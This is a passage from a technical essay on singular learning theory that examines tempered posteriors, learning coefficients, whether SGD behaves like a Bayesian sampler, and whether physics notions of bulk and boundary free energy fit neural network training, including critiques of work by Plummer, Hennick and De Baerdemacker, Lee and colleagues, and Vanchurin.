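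With 10,000 examples and λ = 10, this β is 0.109 and the excess total loss is about 92, the same as the complexity term of the free energy at β = 1. For the ordinary posterior, where β = 1, the nominal excess λ/β is only 10, and fitting noise lowers it further by ν on average. Its excess loss is therefore much smaller than the complexity term in its free energy.

The optimal temperature varies from one data set to another. Watanabe proves that

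β* log n = 1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms,

where U_n is the random variable from his formula for the expected total loss. If the model can represent the true distribution, the variance of U_n is below 1, so in this example the random part typically moves β* by no more than about 7%. Watanabe also shows how to remove the leading term entirely. It contributes the same n L_n(w₀) to the expected total loss at every temperature, so it cancels from a difference:

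(E_β₁[n L_n(w)] − E_β₂[n L_n(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂) → λ,

provided that β₁ and β₂ are both constants divided by log n.

These statements all concern the limit of large n, and they can fail at finite n when there is a second solution. Take solutions A and B with 100,000 examples. At β = 1 the posterior concentrates on B, and the free energy is about 49,691. At β = 1/log n, which is 0.087, nβ is only 8,686, so the posterior concentrates on A. The expected total loss is then about 50,115, which exceeds the free energy by 424, far more than the usual random error. The true β* is 0.545, right where the posterior switches between the solutions. The mismatch persists until n/log n passes 54,500, at about 737,000 examples. Restricting the posterior to a neighbourhood of one solution avoids the problem, because a sampler then cannot move to the other.

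### The variance of the total loss

The total loss of posterior samples has a variance of about λ/β², which is minus the second derivative of the complexity term λ log(nβ).

A physical system's heat capacity measures how much its energy rises with temperature, and equals β² times the variance of the energy. For the tempered posterior, the heat capacity is about λ. In a regular model it is d/2, or one half for each parameter, the same as classical physics assigns to each quadratic term in the energy. A parameter with excess loss w⁴ contributes one quarter.

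Physicists look for peaks in the heat capacity to find phase transitions, and the two-solution example has such a peak. With 100,000 examples, the heat capacity is about 10 while the posterior is concentrated at A and about 60 while it is concentrated at B. At the switch, half of the posterior samples come from each solution, their total losses differ by about 908, and the heat capacity is about 61,000. A peak this large reflects the jump between solutions, so it makes no sense to divide by it or interpret it as a learning coefficient.

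Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, identifies specific heat with the singular fluctuation ν instead. ν comes from V, the sum over the training set of the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood, and WAIC uses the same sum. Plummer claims that ν at β = 1 is exactly half the curvature of the free energy. The proof equates the sum of the single-example variances with the variance of the total log-likelihood, but the latter also includes the covariances between examples, which are not zero here. The stated identity also has the wrong sign, since the free energy curves downwards.

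Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1 shows why ν should be calculated from the posterior variances of the single-example losses rather than the variance of the total loss. With a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior for the mean is centred on the sample average and has variance 1/n. Raising the mean improves the fit to examples above the average and worsens the fit to examples below it. The single-example variances add up to about 1, but these changes cancel in the total loss, leaving only a quadratic term with variance 1/2. Halving the sum of the single-example variances gives 1/2, the correct value of ν in a regular model with one parameter, while halving the variance of the total loss gives 1/4, which is wrong. With d parameters, the sum is about d and the variance of the total loss is d/2.

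Watanabe's formulas make it possible to say what the curvature measures in general. On average over data sets, the expected total loss at fixed β is n L(w₀) + λ/β − ν(β), where ν may depend on β. If one can differentiate this term by term, the average variance of the total loss is

λ/β² + dν/dβ.

The curvature thus depends on λ and on how ν changes with temperature, but not on ν itself. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν is constant and equal to λ, so the variance at β = 1 happens to equal ν. In singular models, the curvature need not track ν.

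Plummer's intuition that ν describes a response of the posterior is still partly right. If each example had its own inverse temperature, or weight, raising the weight of one example would raise its expected log-likelihood at a rate equal to the posterior variance of that log-likelihood. V is the sum of these individual responses, whereas the heat capacity describes the response to changing every weight at once. This helps explain why WAIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets the weight of one example at a time to zero.

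Plummer tested the interpretation by sampling a two-component Gaussian mixture and a reduced-rank regression (a linear model whose coefficient matrix has limited rank), each with 200 examples, at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. As β rose, the estimate of ν fell smoothly, and so did the variability of structural quantities such as the share of examples assigned to each mixture component. These experiments cannot show whether the specific heat is ν or λ, because the theory gives λ = ν when, as in both models, the fitted structure has the same size as the true one and the only degeneracy is a symmetry of the parameters.

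A later paper, Plummer (2026), *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, lists the variance of the total as the heat capacity and the sum of single-example variances as a separate quantity. It makes a softer claim, that one may interpret ν as the leading contribution to the curvature. The part of the paper that holds regardless is an identity for any quantity f that depends on the parameters:

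d/dβ E_β[f] = Cov_β(f, log-likelihood of the whole training set).

The expectation of f therefore cannot change faster with β than the product of the standard deviations of f and the total loss, so a sudden change in the posterior requires large fluctuations. In the two-solution example, let f be 1 at B and 0 at A. At the switch, its expectation rises at a rate of about 227 per unit of β, the fastest the bound allows.

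In a network with ten hidden units, Plummer found that the effective number of active units fell as β rose, with the largest fluctuations around the transition. At very small β, the number of active units does not indicate λ, because the parameters come almost straight from the prior, under which many units are active whether or not they help. The fall therefore need not contradict the two-solution example, where a larger β favours the more complex solution. The paper's experiments track structural quantities, their fluctuations and the WAIC term, but not the variance of the total loss, so they do not test the claim about curvature.

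### Whether ordinary training has an inverse temperature

The experimenter chooses β in a Bayesian calculation and in Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step. If the steps are small and the noise is set to match β, the parameters eventually follow the tempered posterior. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no setting for β. Its noise comes from computing each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the amount of noise depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the position in parameter space.

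There is some evidence that training with SGD still gives results similar to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared the probability that SGD finds a given function with that function's posterior probability. They concluded that the posterior is the main determinant of what SGD finds, and that settings such as the batch size and learning rate have secondary effects. This supports a rough correspondence but doesn't give a value for β.

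For a single parameter one can work out a value. Let the average loss be quadratic with curvature h, and let the batch gradient have noise of variance σ². A formula in Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, gives the long-run variance of the parameter at learning rate η when the curvature is the same in every batch:

ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

For small η, SGD's variance is about ησ²/(2h). The tempered posterior has variance 1/(nβh), so the two match when nβ = 2/(ησ²). With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, β is 0.4. A larger batch raises β by reducing σ², and a larger learning rate lowers β. If SGD sampled from this posterior, it would favour solution A at a learning rate of 0.01 (nβ = 20,000) and solution B at 0.003 (nβ ≈ 67,000).

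With many parameters, the match with a tempered posterior holds only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Ignashin and colleagues assume, on empirical grounds, that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. For small steps, the long-run variance is then about the same in every sharply curved direction, whereas a tempered posterior would be narrower where the curvature is higher. Each direction therefore has its own β, which is lowest in the sharpest directions.

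The flat directions are a worse problem because they are what makes λ small. Ignashin and colleagues find that the variance along a nearly flat direction grows in proportion to the number of steps, with no sign of levelling off over the period they consider. They report this separation between confined and drifting directions in vision and language models. If the parameters never settle in these directions, SGD has no long-run distribution to compare with a posterior.

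Treating SGD as Langevin dynamics can fail when the learning rate is not small. For example, if the curvature varies between batches with mean 1 and variance 3.5, and the learning rate is 0.5, the Langevin approximation predicts a finite variance for the weights, but under the actual SGD updates that variance grows by a factor of 1.125 at each step.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late SGD nevertheless approaches a tempered posterior within a region of parameter space. In Brownian motion, a particle's typical distance from its starting point grows in proportion to √t, where t is time, but they find that the distance travelled by network weights grows more slowly than this late in training. They compare SGD to diffusion through a porous material in which the low-loss parameters are the pores. The local learning coefficient describes the volume of the pores,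 and another number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast SGD spreads into them. The distance travelled then grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)), and the effective diffusion coefficient is

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. In a steady state, the density of the parameters is proportional to exp(−γL_m(w)/D_ξ), where γ is the learning rate and m is the number of examples. Comparing this with exp(−mβL_m(w)) gives β = γ/(m D_ξ).

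The derivation needs several conditions:

- Training uses plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, and has reached a late stage near a critical point of the loss.
- The parameter space is bounded and the gradient noise is Gaussian.
- The noise covariance is proportional to the matrix of second derivatives, and nearly all of that matrix's eigenvalues are close to zero. A single number is supposed to be able to replace the full matrix of diffusion coefficients.
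- The learning coefficient is roughly constant across the region, which excludes transitions between solutions.
- A steady state exists. In the abstract of the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hennick and De Baerdemacker state this reservation themselves with the words "if it exists".

Replacing the matrix with a single number looks like the weakest step. The proof makes the difference between them small by shrinking the learning rate or enlarging the batch. But this reduces the noise by the same factor in every direction, so it doesn't change the ratios between directions, which determine whether one β fits all of them. The condition on the learning coefficient also limits what the result can explain. Since D_ξ depends on λ, solutions A and B would have different values of β, and the formula for a single region does not determine how much time SGD spends near each solution.

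Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the prediction by training 500 small networks on a toy task, classifying points from two interleaved half-moons. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD solutions with its share under an approximate Bayesian posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction for temperature, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. This agreement is weaker evidence for the prediction because they chose ξ by checking which value made the theoretical SGD distribution fit the observed one. They also started the posterior sampler from SGD solutions with low loss and a low learning coefficient.

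Their measurements on larger networks are stronger evidence that the weights move slowly than that λ plays its predicted role. The theory predicts that d_s is at most λ, and this held for all six vision and language models they tested. However, they computed d_s by fitting a slope to the distance travelled and multiplying it by 2λ, so the inequality holds whenever the slope is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ.

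The sceptical forum post *my impression of singular learning theory* raises a more basic objection, that it is easy to see why SGD would favour broad basins but not why it would be drawn to the singular points where the posterior concentrates. Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer a possible mechanism. They derive that the time SGD takes to leave a region is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerated excess loss, so SGD stays longer where λ is small. But the derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong along all flat directions and that the gradient there is zero. It also does not cover Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the learning coefficient correlated strongly with the distance the weights travelled under SGD, but not under Adam.

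## Whether the two terms are a bulk and a boundary

The physics formulas for temperature and heat capacity carry over exactly to the tempered posterior. "Bulk" and "boundary" also come from statistical physics, and the obvious way to apply them to the free energy is to call the leading term n L_n(w₀) the bulk and the complexity term λ log n the boundary. No text in singular learning theory seems to use the names this way, so whether they fit depends entirely on how well the analogy holds.

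### Bulk, surface and corner terms in physics

Atoms inside a solid have neighbours on all sides, while atoms at the surface lack some. The free energy of a large body therefore has a part proportional to its volume and a smaller correction proportional to its surface area. *The three-dimensional O(n) φ⁴ model on a strip with free boundary conditions* (2015) gives formal definitions for a film of thickness L. If f_L is the free energy per unit of face area, then:

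- the bulk free energy f_b is the limit of f_L/L as the film gets thicker
- the excess free energy is f_L − L f_b
- the surface free energy f_s is half the limit of the excess, because the film has two faces.

Unlike the bulk free energy, the surface free energy depends on the conditions at the film's two faces. It is zero under periodic boundary conditions, which join the faces so that the film has no edge.

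A flat rectangle has corners as well as edges. Hucht (2017), in *The square lattice Ising model on the rectangle II*, studies a grid of L × M spins, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. Away from the critical temperature, where the spins lose their common direction, the corners add only a constant to the free energy of a large grid. At the critical temperature their contribution grows with the grid:

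F = LM f_b + (L + M) f_s − (1/16) log(LM) + bounded terms.

With 1,000 spins on each side, the edges contribute about 363 and the logarithm about −0.9.

### The number of examples as system size

If the number of examples n corresponds to volume, the analogy holds in two respects. The leading term grows in proportion to n, like a bulk term, because each example adds its own loss. The complexity term is a correction whose share of the total goes to zero as n grows.

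The λ log n term does not fit the definition of a surface term. Averaged over data sets, F_n/n approaches L(w₀), which is therefore the bulk free energy per example, and the excess is about λ log n. In the film, the excess settles to a constant as L grows, but λ log n grows without limit as n increases. A body that expands in all directions does not match either, because its surface grows much faster than a logarithm.

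| Term | When the system doubles | From a thousand units to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk, or leading term | × 2 | × 1,000 |
| Surface of a three-dimensional body | × 1.59 | × 100 |
| Edge of a flat sheet | × 1.41 | × 32 |
| Faces of a film that only gets thicker | unchanged | unchanged |
| Complexity term λ log n | + 0.69λ | × 2 |

Of these physical corrections, only the corner term at the critical temperature is logarithmic, like the complexity term. The coefficients of both terms also depend on little of the microscopic detail. Kischel and Wessel (2024), in *Quantifying nonuniversal corner free-energy contributions in weakly-anisotropic two-dimensional critical systems*, explain that if the fluctuations are equally strong in all directions, the corner coefficient depends only on the corner angles and the broad class the system belongs to. The complexity term's coefficient, λ, does not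 depend on how steep the basin is.

But the resemblance is limited. Kischel and Wessel find that the corner coefficient depends on the strengths of the couplings between spins when the fluctuations are stronger in one direction. They stretch the rectangle until the fluctuations are equally strong in every direction, which turns it into a parallelogram with different corner angles. By contrast, stretching the parameter space leaves λ unchanged. The corner logarithm also appears only in a two-dimensional system at its critical temperature, whereas even a model as simple as a biased coin has a complexity term of ½ log n.

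The complexity term is hard to call a boundary term because training examples have no neighbours and none of them sits at an edge. The term arises because all the examples share the same unknown parameters. On average, the i-th example adds about λ/i to it, so the first thousand of a million examples account for about half of λ log n. But those early examples are not a boundary, because the examples are independent and any other thousand could have come first.

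The analogy with physics fits better if n is treated as the inverse temperature instead of the system size, as in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) and *Learning Capacity* (2023). The average energy then corresponds to how much the free energy rises with each added example, U = L(w₀) + λ/n. Both papers define a "learning capacity", −n² dU/dn, by analogy with the heat capacity. For this U it equals λ, which is also the approximate heat capacity of the tempered posterior. The leading term corresponds to the lowest energy the system can reach, and the complexity term to the energy of thermal motion above that minimum.

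In this mapping, the size of the system is the size of the model, and the complexity term also behaves like a bulk term. If two networks have separate parameters and separate tasks, their joint normalising integral is a product of two integrals, so their free energies add. Lin (2010) proves in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that the learning coefficients also add whenever the loss is a sum of parts with separate parameters. A hundred independent copies of a small network therefore have a hundred times its λ and a hundred times its lowest loss.

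### The edge of a low-loss region

The set of parameters whose excess loss is below ε has a real boundary in parameter space. Its volume is proportional to ε^λ when the multiplicity is 1, so the fraction with an excess loss below 0.9ε is 0.9^λ. For λ = 50, this is about 0.5%, and the other 99.5% lies in the outermost tenth of the loss range. For λ = 1/2, the outermost tenth contains only 5% of the volume. The volume therefore concentrates near the boundary when the learning coefficient λ is large, as in a high-dimensional ball, where nearly all the volume is close to the surface.

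This is closer to the physics of hyperbolic lattices than to that of an ordinary solid, where the surface is a small part of the whole. A hyperbolic lattice is a grid in which each new layer has several times as many sites as the last. If the factor is three, the outermost layer contains two-thirds of all sites. *Tensor Networks* (2020) reports that the phase transition of such a lattice can be located correctly only after removing the outer layers' contribution from the free energy. The "bulk free energy" of the remaining inner layers has a singularity exactly at the transition temperature.

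If we do the same subtraction on a low-loss region, removing the outermost tenth of its loss range, the remaining volume is 0.9^λ times the original and still proportional to ε^λ. The exponent is the same at every depth, so we can't assign the complexity term to the shell rather than the interior.

The value of ε is arbitrary, but posterior samples concentrate at a particular height above the minimum loss. With λ = 50, β = 1 and no noise, the total excess loss of a posterior sample has mean 50 and standard deviation 7, and the chance that it is below 25 is about 7 in a million. The best parameters have the highest likelihood, but there are so few parameters near the minimum that posterior samples occupy a thin shell above it. The height of this shell is λ/β, the complexity term in the expected total loss. This is the closest link between the complexity term and a boundary, but λ/β is only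 a small part of the free energy's λ log n.

### The edge of the parameter space

The set of allowed parameters may also have an edge, and λ can change if the best parameter lies on it. In the earlier example, the excess loss was w on the interval from 0 to 1, so the loss sloped upward from its minimum at the edge. This gives λ = 1, whereas a quadratic minimum in the interior gives λ = 1/2.

*The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2014) analyses a real model of this kind. The model describes counts of random events with a Poisson distribution, whose rate θ can't be negative. If the true rate is zero, every count is zero, and the loss per example is θ. With a uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1, the normalising integral is (1 − e^(−n))/n, so the free energy is almost exactly log n. The leading term is zero, and the complexity term at 1,000 examples is 6.9,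 twice the ½ log n of a regular one-parameter model.

The prior has unusual influence at such an edge. If its density is proportional to θ^(α−1), then λ = α. Bochkina and Green show that the 95% credible interval for θ runs from 0 to 1.92/n for α = 1/2, and only to 0.27/n for α = 0.05. A small enough α makes the interval as short as desired, even with a single observation.

An edge alone doesn't change λ, though. Bochkina and Green distinguish directions in which the loss slopes at the edge from those in which it is level. In the sloping directions, the posterior's width shrinks as 1/n. In the level ones, the posterior is a truncated bell curve whose width shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. For example, if the excess loss is w² on the interval from 0 to 1, the region where it is below ε has volume √ε. That is half the volume for the interval from −1 to 1, but the exponent is still 1/2.

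If a neural network can represent the true distribution, the level case is the natural one. As long as every output has positive probability and the loss is smooth, the expected first derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at the true parameter, even on an edge. If the network cannot represent the true distribution, the loss can slope at the best allowed parameter. For example, if a regression model can only use weights between 0 and 1 but the true weight is 2, the best allowed weight is 1, where the loss is still falling.

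With several parameters, the effect depends on the shape of the allowed region. Lin's example is the function xy² in two wedges that meet at the origin:

- Where 0 ≤ x ≤ y, the exponent is 2/3. Along the edge x = 0 the function rises only in proportion to x, which on its own would give an exponent of 1. The smaller value comes from the corner, where shrinking both coordinates by a factor r shrinks the function by r³ and the area by r².
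- Where 0 ≤ y ≤ x, the exponent is 1/2, because the wedge includes the edge y = 0, along which the function rises in proportion to y².

Lin also proves that cutting away part of the neighbourhood of a best parameter never lowers the exponent there. The remaining part has no more low-loss volume than the whole, so its low-loss volume can't shrink more slowly than the whole's as ε falls.

Lin applies these rules to a table that classifies 132 patients with schizophrenia by how often relatives visited them and how long they stayed in hospital. The model assumes two hidden groups of patients, with visits and length of stay independent within each group. Its nine parameters are all probabilities, so the parameter space has many edges. For distributions that need both groups, the local learning coefficient is 7/2 at ordinary points and rises to 4 or 9/2 on certain edges. On those edges some cell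 of the table has probability zero, so the learning coefficient is 7/2 if every cell has positive probability.

The exact log of the normalising integral is −273.2. Watanabe's formula with λ = 7/2 gives −275.9, while the BIC, which uses 9/2, gives −280.8. The singular correction reduces the error from 7.6 to 2.7, although Lin had to assume that the best-fitting distribution was the true one.

The complexity term does not come from an edge in any of these examples. If the parameter is an angle, for instance, the parameter space is a circle, which has no edge, like a film with periodic boundary conditions. Such a film has zero surface free energy, but a regular model with an angle as its parameter still has a complexity term of ½ log n.

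The edge of the small ball used to define the local learning coefficient (LLC) does not affect the LLC, provided that the ball is centred on a local minimum of the population loss. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves that every sufficiently small ball around such a minimum gives the same coefficient. By Lin's rule, shrinking the ball can only raise the coefficient or leave it unchanged, and there are only finitely many candidate values, so it must eventually stop changing.

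### The bulk of a spectrum

"Bulk" has a third meaning in the study of matrices, where it means the main mass of eigenvalues as opposed to a few large outliers. For a network, the relevant matrix is the Fisher information matrix or the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Even in regular models, the eigenvalues often span many orders of magnitude. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) notes this when describing earlier work on "sloppy" models, whose small eigenvalues belong to directions that the data barely constrain.

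The bulk of the spectrum affects the complexity term, not the leading term. Suppose that a regular model has 1,000 parameters, each with a prior range of about 1, and that the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰. Its learning coefficient λ is 500. But a million examples noticeably constrain only the 600 directions with curvature above about 10⁻⁶, so the model behaves roughly as if λ were 300. The lowest loss L(w₀), which determines the leading term, is the same however the curvatures are distributed, so calling the leading term the "bulk" would conflict with this use of the word.

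The spectrum at a single point does not determine λ either. A sloppy direction with a curvature of 10⁻¹² still contributes 1/2 to λ. Shirodkar contrasts this with a "dead" direction, in which the Fisher information vanishes at the minimum and the excess loss grows as t^(2k) with distance t, where k is at least 2. In the simplest cases it contributes only 1/(2k). The two kinds of direction are easy to confuse in numerical calculations at the minimum.

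Shirodkar proposes to tell degenerate directions from sloppy ones by measuring the Fisher information along a path towards the minimum. In a degenerate direction, if the loss grows as t^(2k) at distance t from the minimum, the Fisher information falls as t^(2(k−1)) along the path. Halving the distance then divides the Fisher information by 4 if the loss grows as t⁴ and by 16 if the loss grows as t⁶, but hardly changes it in a sloppy direction.

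## Decompositions into the inside and the edges of a network

Lee and colleagues and Vanchurin both describe the boundary as a real part of the network, the input and output layers, where the data enter. The bulk consists of the hidden layers in between.

### A Lagrangian for gradient descent

At each step, SGD changes every parameter θ by −η ∂ℓ/∂θ, where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on the current training example. Lee and colleagues replace the steps with continuous time and then add an acceleration term:

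θ̈ + γθ̇ + ∂ℓ/∂θ = 0, with γ = 1/η.

Each dot is a time derivative. The same equation describes an object sliding downhill through a thick fluid, with γ as the friction. When friction is strong, the acceleration hardly matters and the velocity settles at −η ∂ℓ/∂θ, as in SGD. For example, if ℓ = ½θ² and η = 0.01, continuous gradient descent shrinks θ at a rate of 0.01 per step. Under the damped equation, the rate is 0.010001 after a transient of about a hundredth of a step. In the talk *Neural Networks from the Perspective of Physics*, Yi (2026) derives the same limit for any loss by expanding the parameters in powers of η, but his expansion covers only a stretch of training in which the parameters barely move.

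The acceleration term is there because the damped equation follows from a Lagrangian. In mechanics this is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the path an object takes makes the integral of the Lagrangian over time stationary. Here it is

L = ½ Σ θ̇² − ℓ,

where the sum runs over all weights and biases. Weighting the integral by e^(γt) produces the friction.

### Replacing biases with neurons

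A network with one hidden neuron and one output neuron shows how the split works. Let X be the input, Y the target and σ the activation function. The hidden neuron receives z₁ and the output is z₂:

z₁ = w₀X + b₀

z₂ = w₁σ(z₁) + b₁

Written in terms of weights and biases, the loss is ℓ(w₁σ(w₀X + b₀) + b₁, Y), which ties all four parameters together. In a deep network this expression has one more level of nesting for each layer. Lee and colleagues avoid the nesting by treating z₁ and z₂ as the variables instead of the biases, which are then b₀ = z₁ − w₀X and b₁ = z₂ − w₁σ(z₁). Substituting these into L, with ∂ₜ for the time derivative of a product, gives two groups of terms:

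L_bulk = ½ẇ₀² + ½ẇ₁² + ½ż₁² + ½ż₂² − ż₂ ∂ₜ(w₁σ(z₁)) + ½[∂ₜ(w₁σ(z₁))]²

L_boundary = ½[∂ₜ(w₀X)]² − ż₁ ∂ₜ(w₀X) − ℓ(z₂, Y)

The data X and Y appear only in the boundary part. The bulk part depends on the architecture and the activation function, but its variables still change with the data during training because the boundary terms drive them.

The first boundary term in the published formula has a coefficient of 1 but should have ½, and Yi's slides repeat the error. The term comes from expanding ½ḃ₀² = ½(ż₁ − ∂ₜ(w₀X))². If the bias is constant, then ż₁ = ∂ₜ(w₀X), and the three terms of the expansion must cancel. They cancel with a coefficient of ½ (½ − 1 + ½ = 0), but a coefficient of 1 leaves ½ż₁². The equations of motion and the energy formula that Lee and colleagues give for the first layer agree with ½, so the error seems to be confined to that formula.

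Yi points out that the substitution also requires SGD to use one example at a time. With a batch of 32 examples, a hidden neuron has 32 values of z₁ but only one bias, so the neuron values can't replace the bias. The group's earlier paper, *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks* (Lee, Lee and Yi, 2024), treated neurons as additional variables.

### Locality and homogeneity

Every term of the new Lagrangian involves only one layer or two adjacent layers, a property that Lee and colleagues call locality. If the hidden layers all have the same width and activation function, each also contributes bulk terms of the same form. Lee and colleagues call this homogeneity and compare it to the repeating structure of a crystal. Many methods in physics need both properties. The terms share only their form, since the trained weights can differ completely from layer to layer. Locality holds along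 the depth of the network but not across its width, because in a fully connected network each neuron interacts with every neuron in the adjacent layers.

The equations of motion show what locality amounts to. For the small network, those of the two neurons are

b̈₁ + γḃ₁ = −∂ℓ/∂z₂

b̈₀ + γḃ₀ = w₁σ′(z₁) · (b̈₁ + γḃ₁),

where b₀ and b₁ now abbreviate the expressions in z and w. The left-hand sides are the forces on the two biases. The output error sets the force on b₁, and multiplying it by w₁σ′(z₁) gives the force on b₀. This is the recursion of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients layer by layer. Lee and colleagues set their locality apart from that of backpropagation, which in their view mainly reflects how one computes gradients. But in this example their equations reduce to the same recursion. It also has no time delay, so a change in the last layer immediately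 changes the force on the first.

In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Jiheon Lee (2026) measured how strongly layers influence each other's learning. Lee trained 512 networks with each of two optimisers, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Langevin dynamics. Each network had five layers of weights and learned addition modulo 113. At many stages of training, Lee copied a network, pushed the weights of one layer by roughly a tenth of their size over 32 updates, and trained the copy alongside the original. Lee measured the response of every other layer by the change in its stable rank, roughly the number of patterns its weights are spread across.

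Early in training, the responses were weak and had no stable order by distance. Later, adjacent layers responded most and distant ones least in almost all of the AdamW networks and more than nine in ten of the Langevin ones. The Lagrangian has the same local form throughout training, so that form alone cannot explain a preference for adjacent layers that develops only as training proceeds. Jiheon Lee instead connects the preference to adjacent layers aligning, so that the strongest output patterns of one layer become the strongest input patterns of the next. Both optimisers used the whole training set at every step, so the experiment does not directly test the bulk-boundary decomposition.

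### The flow of energy

Lee and colleagues use locality and homogeneity to derive an equation for the flow of energy through the network. The total energy is the kinetic energy plus the loss, ½Σθ̇² + ℓ, up to a factor that depends only on time. They divide it among the neurons, giving each hidden neuron half of the kinetic energy of the weights attached to it. For a neuron in the bulk, the equation is

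change in energy = −γ · (dissipation) + (current from the previous layer) − (current to the next layer).

The currents take a different form at the input layer, and the loss adds its own current at the output layer. Lee and colleagues note that the division among neurons isn't unique, and a different division would change the currents.

At ordinary learning rates, almost all of this energy is the loss. While the example stays the same, the velocities are close to −η times the gradient. With η = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, the kinetic energy is 0.00005, while the loss falls by about 0.01 per step. The loss belongs to the output neurons, but friction acts on the parameters of every layer, so energy must flow backwards from the output to be dissipated in the earlier layers. The total dissipation per step is η times the squared length of the gradient, which is easy to measure without the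 decomposition.

Lee and colleagues expect the equation to help find places where energy transfer is inefficient or too concentrated. They also suggest it shows how a network stores the information in its training examples, but they give no formula linking energy to information. They leave empirical validation to future work.

### What happens when the example changes

SGD switches to a new example at every step, so X jumps. The parameters barely move at that moment, but z₁ = w₀X + b₀ jumps along with X, which makes its velocity infinite. Suppose that w₀ = 1, that the parameters stay fixed, and that X goes from 0 to 1 over a short time τ. Then ż₁ = 1/τ. During the switch, the bulk part gains ½ż₁² and the boundary part gains ½ż₁² − ż₁² = −½ż₁². Integrated over the switch, and leaving out the weighting factor, these contributions are 1/(2τ) and −1/(2τ):

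| Duration of the switch, in steps | Bulk part | Boundary part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

The sum is always zero, as it should be when no parameter moves. But in SGD the switch is instantaneous, so neither part has a finite value. The terms for z₂ don't add to the problem, because they cancel within the bulk part.

The energies of individual neurons have the same defect. During the switch, the formulas give the hidden neuron an energy of −¼[∂ₜ(w₁σ(z₁))]² and, apart from the loss, give the output neuron the same amount with a positive sign. Both grow without limit as the switch gets shorter. The current entering at the input layer is proportional to Ẋ, so it is zero while an example is in use. At each switch, it depends on how one interpolates between the two inputs. Giving the two parts definite values would require a rule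 for smoothing the sequence of examples, or a formulation that works with averages. Lee and colleagues suggest treating the randomness of the examples with statistical physics in later work.

The loss ℓ(z₂, Y) lies entirely in the boundary part. The decomposition therefore splits the Lagrangian, not the training loss, into bulk and boundary terms.

The damping constant γ = 1/η is also different from an inverse temperature β. An object in a warm fluid experiences friction and random kicks, but its long-run distribution over positions depends on the temperature and not on the friction. Since the β that best matches SGD also depends on the gradient noise, two training runs with the same η have the same γ but can have different values of β.

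### Vanchurin's two losses

Vanchurin (2020), in *Towards a theory of machine learning*, describes a network by the outputs x of all its neurons, including the inputs. In a normal forward pass, each non-input neuron satisfies xᵢ = f(Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ). There are then two ways to measure how badly the network fits an example:

- For the boundary loss, every neuron obeys this rule and the output may miss the target. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors at the output neurons.
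- For the bulk loss, the input and output neurons are held at the values in the data, and the neurons may break the rule. The loss is half the sum of all the squared violations, with the hidden neurons set to whatever values make this sum smallest.

Vanchurin introduces the bulk loss for unsupervised learning, which has no targets, so the boundary loss is always zero. In a feedforward network without targets, the violations are also zero, so he adds a local objective for each neuron, such as a reward for outputs near the extremes of its range.

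A chain of three neurons with no biases and the identity as activation function shows how the two losses are related. The hidden neuron should equal wX and the output v times the hidden neuron, so the output error is e = Y − vwX. The boundary loss is e²/2. If the output is held at Y, the hidden neuron can move part of the way towards a value that suits the target, and the smallest possible sum is

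e² / (2(1 + v²)).

With e = 1 and v = 1, the boundary loss is 0.5 and the bulk loss is 0.25. Tripling v and dividing w by three leaves the network's function and the boundary loss unchanged but lowers the bulk loss to 0.05. Unlike the bulk loss, the empirical loss L_n(w) is always the same for two parameter settings that give the same function. The boundary and bulk losses are alternatives, and their sum has no particular meaning.

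*Towards a theory of quantum gravity from neural networks* (Vanchurin, 2021) later comes closer to a real split by defining the boundary loss as the violations at the boundary neurons only. The bulk loss is then the boundary loss plus the contributions of the hidden neurons and any local objectives.

### Vanchurin's inverse temperature

Suppose that someone knows only that training has reduced the average bulk loss to some value U. Many distributions over the neuron states x are compatible with that. Vanchurin chooses the one with the largest entropy, which is

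p(x) ∝ exp(−βH(x)),

where H(x) is the bulk loss of state x and β takes whatever value makes the average equal to U. This has the same form as the tempered posterior, but it is a distribution over neuron states for fixed weights and biases. It also does not contain the number of examples n.

The free energy in this theory is F = −(1/β) log Z, where Z is the normalising integral. At what Vanchurin calls learning equilibrium, training has minimised U, so small changes to the weights and biases no longer affect it. From this he concludes that the free energy splits into two terms:

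F = A(β) − C(w, b)/β.

A is the thermodynamic free energy, and C is what he calls the complexity of the network.

Log Z splits into a function of β plus a function of w along a connected set of parameters if U is stationary at every point of the set for every β in the range considered. A minimum at a single point is not enough. For example, if log Z = −β(w − 1)², then U = (w − 1)² has its minimum at w = 1, but log Z does not split this way.

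To calculate A and C, Vanchurin approximates the bulk loss by a quadratic function of the neuron states. Let gᵢ be the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes its curvature. Without local objectives, the free energy is then

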